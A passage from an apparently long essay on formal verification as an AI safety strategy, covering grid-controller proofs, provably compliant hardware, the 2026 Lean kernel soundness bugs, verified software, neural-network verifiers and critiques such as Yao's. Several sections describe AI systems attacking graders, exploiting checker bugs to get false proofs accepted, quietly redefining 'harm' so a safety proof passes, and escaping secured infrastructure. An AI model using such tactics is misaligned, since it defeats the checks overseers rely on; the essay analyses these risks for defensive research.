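The same method with 100 measurements instead of one would take about 10³⁰⁰ tests. A large enough finite computer could run them, but real computers need a shortcut. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) suggests certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which assign each state of the grid a number that the controller must reduce. Here the number can be |x|. If the batteries always at least halve the deviation, the next deviation is at most |x|/2 + 0.1, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.2. The frequency therefore keeps moving back towards the range within 0.2 Hz of its target. For a large grid, people can't write such a function by hand, but they can train a neural network to represent one. Finding the function is difficult, but checking it takes much less computation.

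Suppose two large solar farms run the same software and the same fault shuts both down, so that d reaches 0.3. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this grid. The engineers could raise the limit on d in the model to 0.3, but then no controller can satisfy the specification. If disturbances of 0.3 continue in one direction, the batteries can cancel only 0.25 each second, so the deviation grows by at least 0.05 a second until it violates the specification. A more powerful search wouldn't find a controller that works, because the grid needs larger batteries.

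The engineers might instead keep the limit at 0.1 and estimate how often the grid will exceed it. If the probability of exceeding it is one in a million each second, the guarantee has about a 92% chance of holding for a day, but only about a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of holding for a year. To raise the one-year figure to 99%, the probability must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per second. To show this from records alone, with the usual 95% confidence, the engineers would need about 300 years of records with no disturbance above the limit, and the grid would have to stay the same throughout.

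Safety engineers usually get such small numbers by combining larger ones. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, two redundant components each fail with a probability of at most 1/n, so if their failures are independent, both fail with a probability of at most 1/n². Two components that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million uses. This calculation can go wrong for the solar farms, whose failures are not independent because they share software.

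A monitor can check the model while the grid is running. After each second, it subtracts the old deviation and the batteries' correction from the new deviation, which leaves d. If |d| comes close to 0.1, the monitor hands control to a backup. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the main controller may be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car, so the backup needs its own proof under weaker assumptions. The backup could, for example, cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The monitor helps if disturbances grow gradually, but if d jumps from 0.05 to 0.3 in one second, the frequency may already be outside its limits when the monitor detects the jump.

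The specification is incomplete too. It doesn't define which customers the backup may cut off, and it would allow a controller that makes blackouts more likely in some other way. Ammann mentions a more general kind of rule, which limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. For example, the controller might have to keep the yearly chance of a blackout within one in 10,000 of what it would be without the controller. As with the two drugs, the verifier can't check this from records alone, so it needs a second model, of the same grid with the controller switched off.

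### Proof-carrying code and compliant hardware

The grid's theorem also assumes that the frequency readings are true and that the network in the proof is the one controlling the batteries. An attacker could make either assumption false. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to the hardware for this reason. Their plan has these main parts:

- Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification.
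- Provably compliant hardware checks such proofs and refuses to run any code that lacks one.
- Provable contracts are rules that secure hardware enforces before a machine acts, such as a rule about who can start a DNA synthesis machine.
- Provable meta-contracts limit how people can create or change the other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply the plan to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses an AGI to design and release a virus. The design software wouldn't produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, the chips wouldn't run uncertified software, and the synthesis machine and the drones would also require proofs. The attack would have to get past all of these checks.

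Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they don't expect to deploy them. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary code with a proof. The AI that learned the task might do the rewriting itself, but they acknowledge that this may take an AGI, which some researchers would consider too late. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the trained network and extract what it has learned.

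Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that proof is the only path to safety. This theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems, states that a sentence has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that obeys them. Since real computers have finitely many states, they infer that a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AGI may find a way to violate it.

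If no safety proof exists for a finite machine in a finite world model, the machine can reach an unsafe state, because otherwise a complete list of its reachable states would prove it safe. This doesn't hold for programs with unlimited memory. If T is consistent, the program that does harm only if it finds a contradiction in T has no safety proof in T, yet no AGI can make it do harm. When no proof exists, the completeness theorem guarantees only that a violation occurs in some structure that obeys the axioms, and that structure may contain "numbers of steps" that no real run can reach. Even for a finite machine, engineers may fail to find a proof that exists. So a missing proof is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the machine has a flaw.

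The argument also doesn't show that a machine with a safety proof is secure in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. An engineer could have proved that the missiles would never launch without the correct code, but anyone who guessed the code could still have launched them.

Tegmark and Omohundro list the missing pieces as research problems. Researchers would need to treat each physical device as a computation and limit the errors this introduces. An attacker can alter the picture from a single camera, so the system would have to compare several sensors. Chips would need to detect tampering and erase their secret keys, although an attacker could then disable a chip by triggering the tamper detection. In one known attack, a chip contains a tiny hidden capacitor, and running a rare instruction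 slowly charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the intended circuit would not cover that capacitor, so someone has to inspect the chips or secure the factory.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

Dickson argues that nobody should expect to have proofs of this kind soon for the most serious AI threats. One reason is that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Engineers used formal verification for the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but only to rule out faults in the program. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around a fifth of the risk. If perfect verification removed that fifth, about 40% of missions would still fail.

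Dickson also objects that the worst threats are too complicated to model, that nobody can measure the initial conditions, and that AI won't help enough with either problem until it is already superintelligent. Dickson adds that nobody can easily tell whether a given machine is the one the proof describes. Users of an internet chatbot have no way to check. Inspectors of a physical machine would need continuous access to the hardware and the designs, which AI companies may refuse and which would create new security risks.

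The problem is clearest in biology, where deciding whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating whole human bodies over several years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A commenter on Dickson's post called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Each description fits part of the proposals. Engineers can already verify a machine that checks each order against a fixed list, because its specification is about strings of letters, but the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Tegmark and Omohundro's design software, which must prove that its products are safe for humans, would need the biology that Dickson says is missing.

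Another commenter asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. Omohundro replied that his focus is on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. He wants engineers to design systems so that adversaries in a specified class provably can't break specified safety criteria, such as keeping a cryptographic key secret. Engineers can already do this, but it takes so much work that they usually try it only when the stakes are high, and he expects AI to make it fast and cheap. Dickson's objections affect this narrower aim much less than they affect a proof about an AGI:

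| Objection | A proof that an AGI is safe | A proof that infrastructure resists specified attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs cover symbols, not the physical world | Applies in full, because an AGI may affect almost anything | Applies to hardware, and less to software |
| The threat is too complicated to model | Applies, because harm depends on people and biology | Mostly avoided, because the model covers only the device and the permitted attacks |
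| Nobody can measure the initial conditions | Applies | Mostly avoided, because engineers can start a device in a known state |
| AI will help too late | Applies to the model and the specification | Weaker, because much of the work is finding proofs |
| The machine may not match the proof | Applies | Applies |

Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help find proofs, and it already has. Kang and Kim report that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with versions that a computer can check. The release doesn't show that AI can supply an accurate model of a human body, which was the harder part of the objection.

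The narrower aim depends on the "specified class" of adversary, which is part of the world model. The class might contain every attacker who can send any message over the network but can't open the computer's case. It can't contain every attacker, since Tegmark and Omohundro accept that someone who uses enough energy can probably destroy any device. An AGI that finds an attack outside the class can break in even if the proof is correct.

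Infrastructure built on provable contracts could be secure in the real world but insecure in the thought experiment if the attacker also has unlimited computation. Provable contracts rely on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can practically produce. An attacker with unlimited computation can try every possible signature until one passes the check. The usual security proofs therefore assume that the attacker's computing power is limited, and most also rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Some methods remain secure without such a limit, such as encrypting a message with a random key of the same length that is never reused, but they don't replace public signatures.

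Secure infrastructure also doesn't make an AGI safe, because an AGI could act outside it. One critic suggested that it might build its own factories underground or in space. Omohundro agreed that a hidden AGI could be a huge problem, and said that his intended final state requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. Even then, proving that a program resists attack is easier than proving that it threatens nothing else. The first proof requires a model of the program and its inputs, while the second requires a model of everything the program might damage, including undiscovered faults in other people's software.

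### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. The first version of its thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that lets the AI's outputs take effect only after verification.

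The second version, which Ammann published as programme director in May 2026, explains that AI had progressed faster than the programme expected. In response, ARIA moved £18 million that it had set aside for fine-tuning machine-learning models into tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also judges that an international consensus on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient by using AI to build secure software, hardware and infrastructure.

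The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs together. One project is a common mathematical language for systems such as the grid, which mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Another is a database that accepts a new claim only if it comes with a proof. As agents take over the search for proofs, people would focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions, which Ammann expects to become the main things people have to trust. For scientific models of the climate or of epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This fits the limits of computation, since a computer can check whether a model contradicts itself or the data, but not whether it is true.

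The programme, which ends in late 2027, is starting with applications in cybersecurity and plans to move to physical systems such as energy and transport as its tools improve. This order makes sense because in cybersecurity, much of the world that the model has to describe is code. The cybersecurity work is also close to Omohundro's aim of securing infrastructure against attacks by AI. But ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so the change isn't evidence that a gatekeeper can't work.

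Starting with software doesn't remove the gap between the model and the world, as the escape through the package registry showed. Ammann lists part of this gap among the programme's open problems: someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using.

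## Trusting the proof checker and the theory

Someone who receives a safety proof also needs to know that it is valid. A proof about an AGI would probably be far too long for people to read, and an AI would probably have written it. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a program checks the proof, so nobody has to read it or trust whatever produced it.

### How a small program checks a long proof

Checking each step of a formal proof takes no insight, and the result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician, a language model or a random number generator produced the proof.

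Proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, leave proof checking to a small kernel. The rest of the program can use search, guesswork or an AI to find proofs, but only the kernel can accept a theorem. If the kernel works correctly, a mistake anywhere else may waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started in 2013, works this way. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how an AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean and proved that, for every file within a size limit, decompressing the compressed file gives back the original. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the kernel checked the proof, but people still have to read the theorem. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller, or limit what the program does with a damaged compressed file.

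Anyone can also write a second kernel. Lean's kernel is written in C++, and there are two independent ones, nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean. If one kernel accepts a false theorem, another may reject it, provided they don't share the mistake.

Kernels also depend on other software. Lean's kernel uses the GMP library for arithmetic with large numbers, and Lean (2026) warns that GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can lead to unsound results in rare cases. The trusted base also includes the processor, the operating system and the compiler that built the kernel. If the theorem is about a program, the trusted base includes whatever turns that program into running code. SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to protect private data, uses its own tool for this step, so users have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

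### Four conditions

Kang and Kim's four conditions for a safety guarantee are a sound checker (one that accepts only genuine proofs), a consistent theory T, adequate definitions, and a model that fits the deployed system. The first two are Π₁ statements, because a single counterexample would refute either one. A halting oracle could settle them by determining whether a search for a wrongly accepted proof, or for a contradiction in T, ever succeeds. No oracle can settle the other two conditions, because they depend on whether a formal text matches people's intentions or a physical machine.

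Mathematicians rely on the same checker, theory and definitions for many theorems, and rarely re-examine them. Kang and Kim point out that the fit between a model and the system it describes, by contrast, is a separate issue for each system, and that attackers test it on the deployed machine.

### Why consistency is enough, and why T can't prove it

A safety claim proved in T is true as long as T is consistent. If the claim were false, some finite run would violate it, and T could also prove that violation, contradicting itself. A consistent theory can still prove a false liveness claim.

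So a proof that T is consistent would be useful, but T can't prove its own consistency. To see why, let R be a program that searches the proofs in T for a proof that R never stops, and stops if it finds one.

1. If T proves that R never stops, R finds the proof and stops. T can follow that finite run, so it also proves that R stops, and T is inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if T is consistent, R never stops.
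3. T contains enough arithmetic to carry out this argument itself. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that R never stops, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. A proof in a stronger theory can be better evidence. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that a version of Lean's theory is consistent if a certain strong set theory is, but anyone relying on his result has to trust that set theory.

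Kang and Kim still consider this a good exchange. Every program with a safety proof relies on the same claim, that T is consistent, which logicians have studied for a century. Without proofs, each new program would need its own unproved safety claim, supported only by tests.

### The Lean bugs of 2026

The checker's soundness has turned out to be a more immediate concern. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. For high-risk cases, including proofs from "unaligned AI", Lean recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes down the theorem. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and replays it outside the sandbox in Lean's kernel, an external checker, or both. The external checker is optional and is off in Lean's sample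 configuration.

Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed several bugs that made it possible to prove False, a statement that is false by definition. Every statement follows from False, so anyone who exploited one of these bugs could "prove" anything.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug doesn't affect comparator, which replays proofs out of reach of the submitted code.

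Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1, whatever the starting number. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof.

The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation. Lean's kernel and the old version of nanoda had unrelated bugs, and the disproof got past each checker by using that checker's own bug. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week and its developer had already fixed it, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.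 Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for that part was translated from Lean's.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. Lean (2026) acknowledges that the bug allowed a proof of any theorem, even with comparator. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected, so the bug may have been there for years.

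The developers then looked for similar problems. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed another soundness bug. According to Lean (2026), this bug could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the three soundness issues listed for version 4.34.0, which came out on 14 September. Each one let a specially constructed input prove False:

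| Where the flaw was | What other checkers did |
|---|---|
| The kernel's record of earlier comparisons | Nanoda caught both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent produced |
| The kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; the developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the bug |
| Memory management in the runtime, the software that supports running Lean programs | Nanoda and other kernels that don't use the runtime were unaffected |

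Nanoda would therefore have missed one of the three. Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, included all the fixes (Lean, 2026). The release notes don't give the dates of Selsam's reports, so we can't tell from them how long the repairs took.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug outside the kernel. Lean can speed up a proof by running compiled code and taking the result as an axiom. For one text-handling function, the compiled code disagreed with the logical definition, which made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The developers merged a fix for a memory problem about three hours after the report and resolved the remaining disagreement within five days. A careful user could have spotted the false proof because Lean lists the axioms each theorem depends on, and this list included an extra one for the compiled code.

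Other proof assistants have had such bugs. AI agents have also found soundness bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions earlier ones in Isabelle and many other systems.

The Lean bugs give mathematicians little reason to doubt theorems they proved in good faith, because exploiting the bugs takes deliberately constructed input. But anyone who accepts proofs from an untrusted AI has to expect such input. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no machine can prove a falsehood in a sound theory, but a machine may still get a faulty checker to accept a false theorem.

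One remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean, whose developers also use Lean to prove theorems about it. The paper reports a correctness proof for parts of the kernel, and work on the proof exposed a soundness bug. The proof had not yet covered the part where the Collatz bug was. Even a complete proof would show only that the program follows the theory's rules. Proving that the theory is consistent would require a stronger theory.

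### The record of verified software

Verified software shows how well proofs work when their authors are honest. The most famous example is seL4, the operating-system kernel whose proof Gerwin Klein and colleagues described in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of code. The kernel took about two person-years to write and the proof about 20, including the development of new tools and methods. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification then found another 144.

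Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumed the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache-management code and hardware all worked correctly. Later researchers extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. Computation can help with this kind of progress because a compiled program has an exact description. But the assumption about the hardware is partly about physical chips, and no proof can remove that part.

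In 2011, Xuejun Yang and three co-authors tested several C compilers, including CompCert, which comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program requires. They compiled randomly generated programs with different compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested sometimes silently produced wrong code. In CompCert, they found such errors in an early part of the compiler that the proof didn't cover. They also found that CompCert's model of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. After the developers fixed these problems, about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert found no more wrong code. This is strong evidence that the proved part worked, although random tests can't show that it has no errors.

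Pedro Fonseca and three co-authors (2017) examined three distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Each system had a proof of correctness. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system, where the developers had made wrong assumptions about how these behave. These bugs violated what Kang and Kim call the condition on the model. Three bugs were in the specifications, which violated the condition on the definitions, and two were in the verification tools, which violated the condition on the checker. None came from an inconsistent theory.

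### When the author of the proof is an adversary

Suppose a flawed checker wrongly accepts one in every 10¹² proof files that honest authors submit. A million such files then have about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the flaw, but an adversary who knows about it can trigger it every time. So years of honest use give little evidence about how a checker will perform against an AI trying to get a false theorem accepted.

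AI systems already attack the programs that judge them. Kang and Kim report that in the Hugging Face incident, the agents first attacked the program that graded their work. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether something similar will happen with proofs. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers have examined and discussed it.

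Max argues that companies will train AI on theorem proving because a checker can reward success automatically, and that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. A model that learned to defeat both the checker and the people watching it could be very good at deceiving humans. Max also mentions attacks such as Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by exploiting the physics of the chip, and which no proof about the checker's code would rule out.

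Thomas expects AI to find and exploit more bugs in Lean, but thinks experts would catch the resulting false proofs. An exported proof is plain data that can't run code, so experts can safely examine it with many tools. A trick that gets past the kernel may fail elsewhere. For example, writing the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. This is a good argument about a single suspicious proof, especially one that claims to settle a famous problem. It is weaker for the thousands of routine proofs that a plan like Tegmark and Omohundro's would need, because experts couldn't spend two days on each.

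An adversary can also fool people without exploiting a bug in the checker. *Adversarial inputs*, part of a guide to Lean's proof checking, points out that a checker won't protect people from valid definitions designed to fool them. Suppose an AI has to prove that a controller never causes harm, and it also supplies the definition of "harm". If the definition depends on hundreds of others, the AI could change one of them so that some injuries no longer count as harm. Every checker would correctly accept the proof, because it would be valid under the changed definition.

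Comparator guards against part of this by having a trusted person write the theorem. For a famous problem in mathematics, that may be enough. Trail of Bits mentions a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic in 13 million lines of Lean, but a reader who trusts the checker needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. A theorem about an AGI's safety would need much longer definitions, since they include the specification and the world model. If an AI writes those as well, people have to audit them as carefully as they would otherwise have audited the proof.

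Unlimited computation would help both attackers and defenders. With a large enough finite computer, an attacker could find every flaw that a file of up to a gigabyte can exploit. Defenders could first run two checkers on every such file and investigate each disagreement, which would leave only the mistakes that both checkers share. A halting oracle could find those too, but only if someone had written down exactly what counts as a proof. Thomas complains that Lean's rules are still partly defined by "whatever the kernel accepts", a standard by which the kernel can't be wrong.

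Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, titled a 2013 post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The histories of seL4 and CompCert support both claims, but people wrote those proofs in good faith. An AGI that writes its own safety proof may be better at finding mistakes in the theorem and the checkers than the people who wrote them. How much the proof improves safety then depends on how well the theorem and the checkers withstand attempts to exploit those mistakes.

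## What survives on real computers

A proof checker runs on an ordinary laptop, but most agents with safety theorems wouldn't run on any existing computer. Engineers can keep the system the theorem describes and accept that it is far too slow, or build a faster one and ask how much of the theorem still applies.

### AIXI with a time limit

AIXItl, the version of AIXI for a finite computer, shows what it costs to keep the theorem. Its designer sets three limits: l is the greatest length, in bits, of the programs it considers, t is the number of steps each program may take per decision, and L is the greatest length of the proofs it searches. AIXItl then works as follows:

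1. Before its first decision, it goes through every possible proof of up to L bits and keeps each program that provably never overestimates the reward it will earn.
2. At each decision, it runs all of these programs for t steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a useless program could win by printing a huge estimate. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the set-up takes on the order of L²·2^L steps, and each decision takes on the order of 2^l·t. With l = 100 bits, about the length of 12 characters of text, and t = 1 million steps, one decision takes about 10³⁶ steps, or 40 billion years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

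With this much computation, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. Hutter doubted that an agent limited to t steps could match every program limited to t steps, so he allowed it a constant multiple of t, where the constant is 2^l. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* applies a similar result to chess, where 2^l·t steps are enough to outdo any brute-force search that takes t steps. If l is 8,000 bits, or 1,000 bytes, the factor is about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Shannon's search through 10¹²⁰ lines of play would take far fewer steps. The guarantee is still about reward, so it gives AIXItl no reason to leave the keyboard alone.

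### Verifying a neural network

The systems people actually build are neural networks, and testing one on every input is just as hopeless. A 28 by 28 greyscale image, a common size for handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images.

Most verification research is about networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and four co-authors proved that deciding whether any input makes such a network violate a given property is NP-complete. This means a violation is quick to check once found, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists in any given network would also give fast methods for many other problems for which none is known.

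One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can represent any such list, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- For each clause, a unit computes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's terms and "not c" counts as 1 − c. The unit outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
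- The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.
- For each variable x, two more units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's other output is the sum of these values.

Some input gives the outputs 1 and 0 exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

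Verifiers can still check many networks because they can handle whole regions of inputs at once. Once a verifier fixes which units are positive and which are 0, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its highest value. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, as many as the 300-bit machine has states. A branch-and-bound verifier avoids checking them all by first calculating rough limits on the output, then splitting the problem only where those limits are too loose.

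Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so adding the two limits shows only that y is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem at 0. When x is 0 or more, the second unit outputs 0, so y is at most 1. When x is negative, the first unit outputs 0, and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the property holds. For larger networks, the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units in the worst case.

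### How far the verifiers get

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound tool that runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The time limit averaged about 140 seconds per problem. These are some of the tasks:

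| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs that can vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays within its safe states |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys rules set by its designers |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
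| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | The plan breaks physical limits by no more than a set amount |
| The image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The label stays the same after small changes to the image |

The properties of the control systems come closest to a safety theorem, because each network combines a controller with a model of the system it controls. These networks are also the smallest. Most of the other properties cover only tiny changes to a single image, so even a perfect score would leave nearly all possible images unchecked.

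In one set of language problems, a network with 4,000 parameters has to recognise, for example, when a user is asking if a chatbot is a robot. Its input is 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the user's sentence. A verifier can prove that the network gives the right answer for every point in some region around these numbers, but the proof doesn't cover the much larger language model that produced them.

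Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it can make the network less accurate. The competition included problems from six image classifiers trained this way. On a full set of 60,000 problems, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5%, even with 1,000 seconds for each. One of the classifiers, which had to withstand colour changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57% of the images correctly and was provably correct and stable on only 35%.

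The verifiers also belong to the trusted base. Many assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results, so an input close to the boundary of a property can end up on either side. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They name as a long-term goal a proof for every "safe" verdict, which a small checker could then confirm.

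### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that barriers like these make safe, highly capable AI impossible. For the computational part of the argument, Yao proves that verifying the safety of a policy (a rule that gives an output for every input) is coNP-complete. This is the counterpart of NP-completeness for claims that no violation exists. The proof turns any logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. A fast verifier for all policies would therefore make it possible to quickly recognise every formula that is always true.

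Yao makes four assumptions:

- The system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes and no answers on a large set of inputs.
- A system counts as safe only if no input at all leads to a catastrophe.
- A higher error rate never lowers the risk.
- Society tolerates fewer errors as AI becomes more capable, and the tolerated rate approaches zero.

These are plausible for an AGI, but they don't lead to Yao's conclusion. Like the undecidability results, the coNP-completeness result applies to a verifier that has to handle every policy, but designers only need one policy with a proof. Yao replies that worst cases matter because a capable AI searches for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to cover every input to the chosen system, and a proof does so. But the hardness result is about the worst choice of system, which designers don't have to build.

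Yao also argues that safe policies are extremely rare. With m yes-or-no inputs there are 2^(2^m) policies that answer yes or no, and if only one of them is safe, a random policy has almost no chance of being safe. The calculation is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that only one policy is safe. If the specification fixes the answer for three combinations of inputs and leaves the rest free, one policy in eight is safe, however large m is.

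According to a related theorem, the safe settings of a ReLU network's parameters have zero volume, so training would never find them. The proof sketch relies on the assumption that a small change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe, which is true only of networks on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose a network has a single weight w, outputs ReLU(w·x) for x between 0 and 1, and is safe if its output never exceeds 1. Every weight up to 1 is then safe, and a network with a weight of 0.5 remains safe after any small change. Yao's own experiment also doesn't fit the theorem well. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold, which is rare but common enough for a computer to find one by trying a few hundred.

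On a large enough finite computer, the coNP result would no longer be an obstacle, but that wouldn't resolve Yao's more basic complaint that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules they want a machine to follow. The complaint fairly describes why φ is hard to write. But one short rule can cover endless cases, as the 100-euro limit does, so Yao is wrong to claim that this difficulty makes safety "logically impossible".

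### A proof about something the computer can't calculate

The pessimistic agent and the 2024 harm estimator use exact Bayesian probabilities, which no real computer can calculate for a rich set of hypotheses. Designers can train a neural network to approximate these probabilities, but the theorems are about the exact values and apply to the network only if someone can bound its error.

A small average error isn't enough for safety, because an agent's search for the best action makes a rare error likely to matter. Suppose a guard blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.05, and the network's estimates are exactly right for all but one of a million possible actions. That action has a 0.2 probability of harm, but the network estimates 0.001. Although the average error is only about 0.0000002, an agent that looks for the best action the guard allows will take the dangerous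 one if it is the best way to reach some goal.

A bound on the network's error for every action would restore the guarantee. If the network were never wrong by more than 0.01, the guard could stop every action whose exact probability exceeds 0.05 by blocking every action the network rates above 0.04. But measuring the largest error requires calculating the exact probabilities, and the network was meant to replace that calculation.

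### LawZero's predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, has made the most developed attempt to argue for safety without such a bound. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system called Scientist AI. Its core is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. The target of its training is the exact Bayesian probability given a fixed set of data, which they write as Pₙ. The system has three stages:

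1. A program rewrites the raw data to separate facts from things people have said. It records a claim from the Flat Earth Society's website as "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that…". Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations count as facts.
2. The Predictor learns to explain these data. When the data record that somebody wrote X, the training procedure makes it consider "X is true" as a possible explanation. It therefore has to estimate how likely X is, and not only how likely people are to write it.
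3. Ordinary code, which people can audit, decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

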